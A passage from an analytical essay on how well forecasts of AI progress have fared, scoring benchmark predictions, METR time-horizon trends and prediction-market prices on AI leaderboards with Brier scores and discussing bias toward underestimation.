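Both of her numbers are close to what extending the trend would have produced. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a straight line gives 169.5. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of 2026 takes 2.3 doublings, or about one every 170 days, and METR's trend at the time doubled every 165 days. Even if both forecasts prove accurate, they can't show that her judgement adds anything to the trend.

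Her forecasts look reasonable so far. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 on the index in September, two points below her median with almost four months to go. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview had already passed her 20th percentile of 15 hours. She expected METR to need new tasks before it could measure 24 hours, and METR added them in November. The final answer may therefore depend on which version of the chart counts.

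### Market prices as forecasts

A prediction market price can be scored like any other probability. Three recorded prices on which company would have the best model on the Text Arena have known outcomes. They come from Struct, 商傳媒 and Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score*, which lists related markets.

| Date of price | Question | Favourite's price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
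| 26 April 2026 | End of April | Anthropic, 91% | Anthropic |
| 12 June 2026 | End of June | Anthropic, 89% | Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | End of October | Google, 70% | Google |

If the prices were accurate, 2.5 of the three favourites would win on average, so three wins are not surprising. Each favourite was also the leader at the time. A rule that always gave the leader 86%, its one-month success rate, would have had a Brier score of 0.020, against 0.037 for the market. Most of the difference comes from October, when traders gave Anthropic 23% although Google was 18 points ahead in the default table. Three questions are too few to show whether traders were too cautious.

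#### The year-end market

Longer-range forecasts are more informative because the leader has time to change. Lance! reported that on 14 August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 66.2% chance of being first on the Text Arena on 31 December, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%. If all the prices summed to 100%, Google and the remaining companies together had less than a 10% chance of leading on that date, but Google was first within seven weeks of the forecast.

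The 66% is almost exactly what a forecaster could have calculated from past leads. In the twelve month-ends up to July, the leading company had changed once in eleven steps. At that rate, the chance of no change in the remaining 4.6 months was

$$e^{-4.6/11}\approx 66\%.$$

Anthropic's price was therefore sensible given its record. Traders did worse at picking the company most likely to overtake it. OpenAI's price was higher than Google's could have been, although OpenAI's best model ranked only 18th a few days later. In another Kalshi market, traders gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro a 27% chance of being released by the end of August. They were right to doubt that model, but its replacement took first place.

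At the end of November, Google's best model led Anthropic's by 20 points in the table from IT之家. On 24 November, Polymarket's traders had given Google about a 97% chance of leading at the end of that month. If Google is still first on 31 December, Kalshi's August prices will score about 1.28 (lower is better), which is poor, but better than the 2 that a forecast of complete certainty in Anthropic would have scored. If Anthropic regains the lead, they will score about 0.15.

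Google's lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that same autumn was brief. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October with a score of 59. Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in mid-November with 65, PYMNTS later reported. A forecast that Google would keep its lead for the next month would have been wrong for this index, although it would have been right for the other leaderboard.

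#### Traders against a panel

Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* listed Anthropic's price in Kalshi's year-end market on LiveBench's coding table as 59% in early April, and the copy that Solflare stored on 10 June listed it as 62%. The price was still near 60% in late August, although Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, withdrawn it and brought it back in between.

商傳媒 reported on 27 August that a panel of eight disagreed. The article calls the panel an AI jury of experts, which could mean people or AI models. The panel's median probabilities were 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for a company without a contract. Fable 5 led by two points, but OpenAI had four of the top six places and had not yet released a coding version of GPT-5.6. Seven of the eight panellists named such a release as the most likely cause of a change.

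The panel gave more weight to models that didn't exist yet, while the traders stayed closer to the current rankings. The market gave Anthropic a 60% chance of winning, and the panel gave it 35%. If Anthropic wins, the market's Brier score will be 0.16 and the panel's 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.12. One result won't settle which approach is better, since both forecasts are compatible with either outcome.

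#### Inside knowledge

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading harms other traders but helps people who use the price for information, because it makes the price more accurate. Kalshi's rules for the coding market forbid trading by anyone with material non-public information.

The argument that insider trading makes prices more accurate is plausible for a single trade. But over time, outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, and a market with fewer traders can be easier to manipulate. Neither effect has been measured in AI markets. The suspected insider bets on OpenAI's December 2025 release can't show whether prices became more accurate overall.

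In a related test, the start-up Arcada Labs gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to see whether they could profit from mispriced contracts over 57 days in early 2026. La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* reports that all six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi. Their losses on Polymarket were smaller, over a shorter period. The models had only 26 markets to choose from on Kalshi, and a trader with good probability estimates can still lose money to fees and price spreads. The result suggests that easy profits are rare, but it doesn't show that prices for AI leaderboards are well calibrated.

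### Which way the errors lean

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022, the 2025 survey, Pimpale and colleagues' three forecasts and the panel's LiveCodeBench forecast together provide 14 benchmark forecasts with known outcomes. Ten were too low, two were too high and two were about right. Both high forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified in the same year, when the record was already close to the maximum score.

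Forecast errors shrank between 2021 and 2025, but forecasters as a group may not have improved, since a change in who was answering could explain much of the difference. AI Digest's respondents mostly followed AI closely and expected fast progress. The forecasts from the experts who answered the LiveCodeBench question in late 2025 were still far too low.

Even AI Digest's respondents badly underestimated some things. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. As on Cybench, this was partly because the baseline was out of date. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an August figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had also assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost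 fivefold in 2025.

How much the tally of ten to two proves depends on how closely the outcomes are related. If 12 independent forecasts were equally likely to be high or low, at least ten would be low only about 2% of the time. These forecasts aren't independent. For $n$ forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

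With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey provide less evidence than two independent tests would. Adding respondents doesn't help, because the number of outcomes stays the same. Counting periods makes more sense, and there are about four: 2021–22, 2022–25, 2025 and the months since. Forecasts tended to be too low in all four, which would happen about 6% of the time if low and high were equally likely.

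The choice of benchmarks may also bias the count. People write forecasting questions about tests where they expect scores to change, and institutes publicise the results that surprised them. Questions about tests where AI barely improved would help check for this bias, but these surveys include hardly any.
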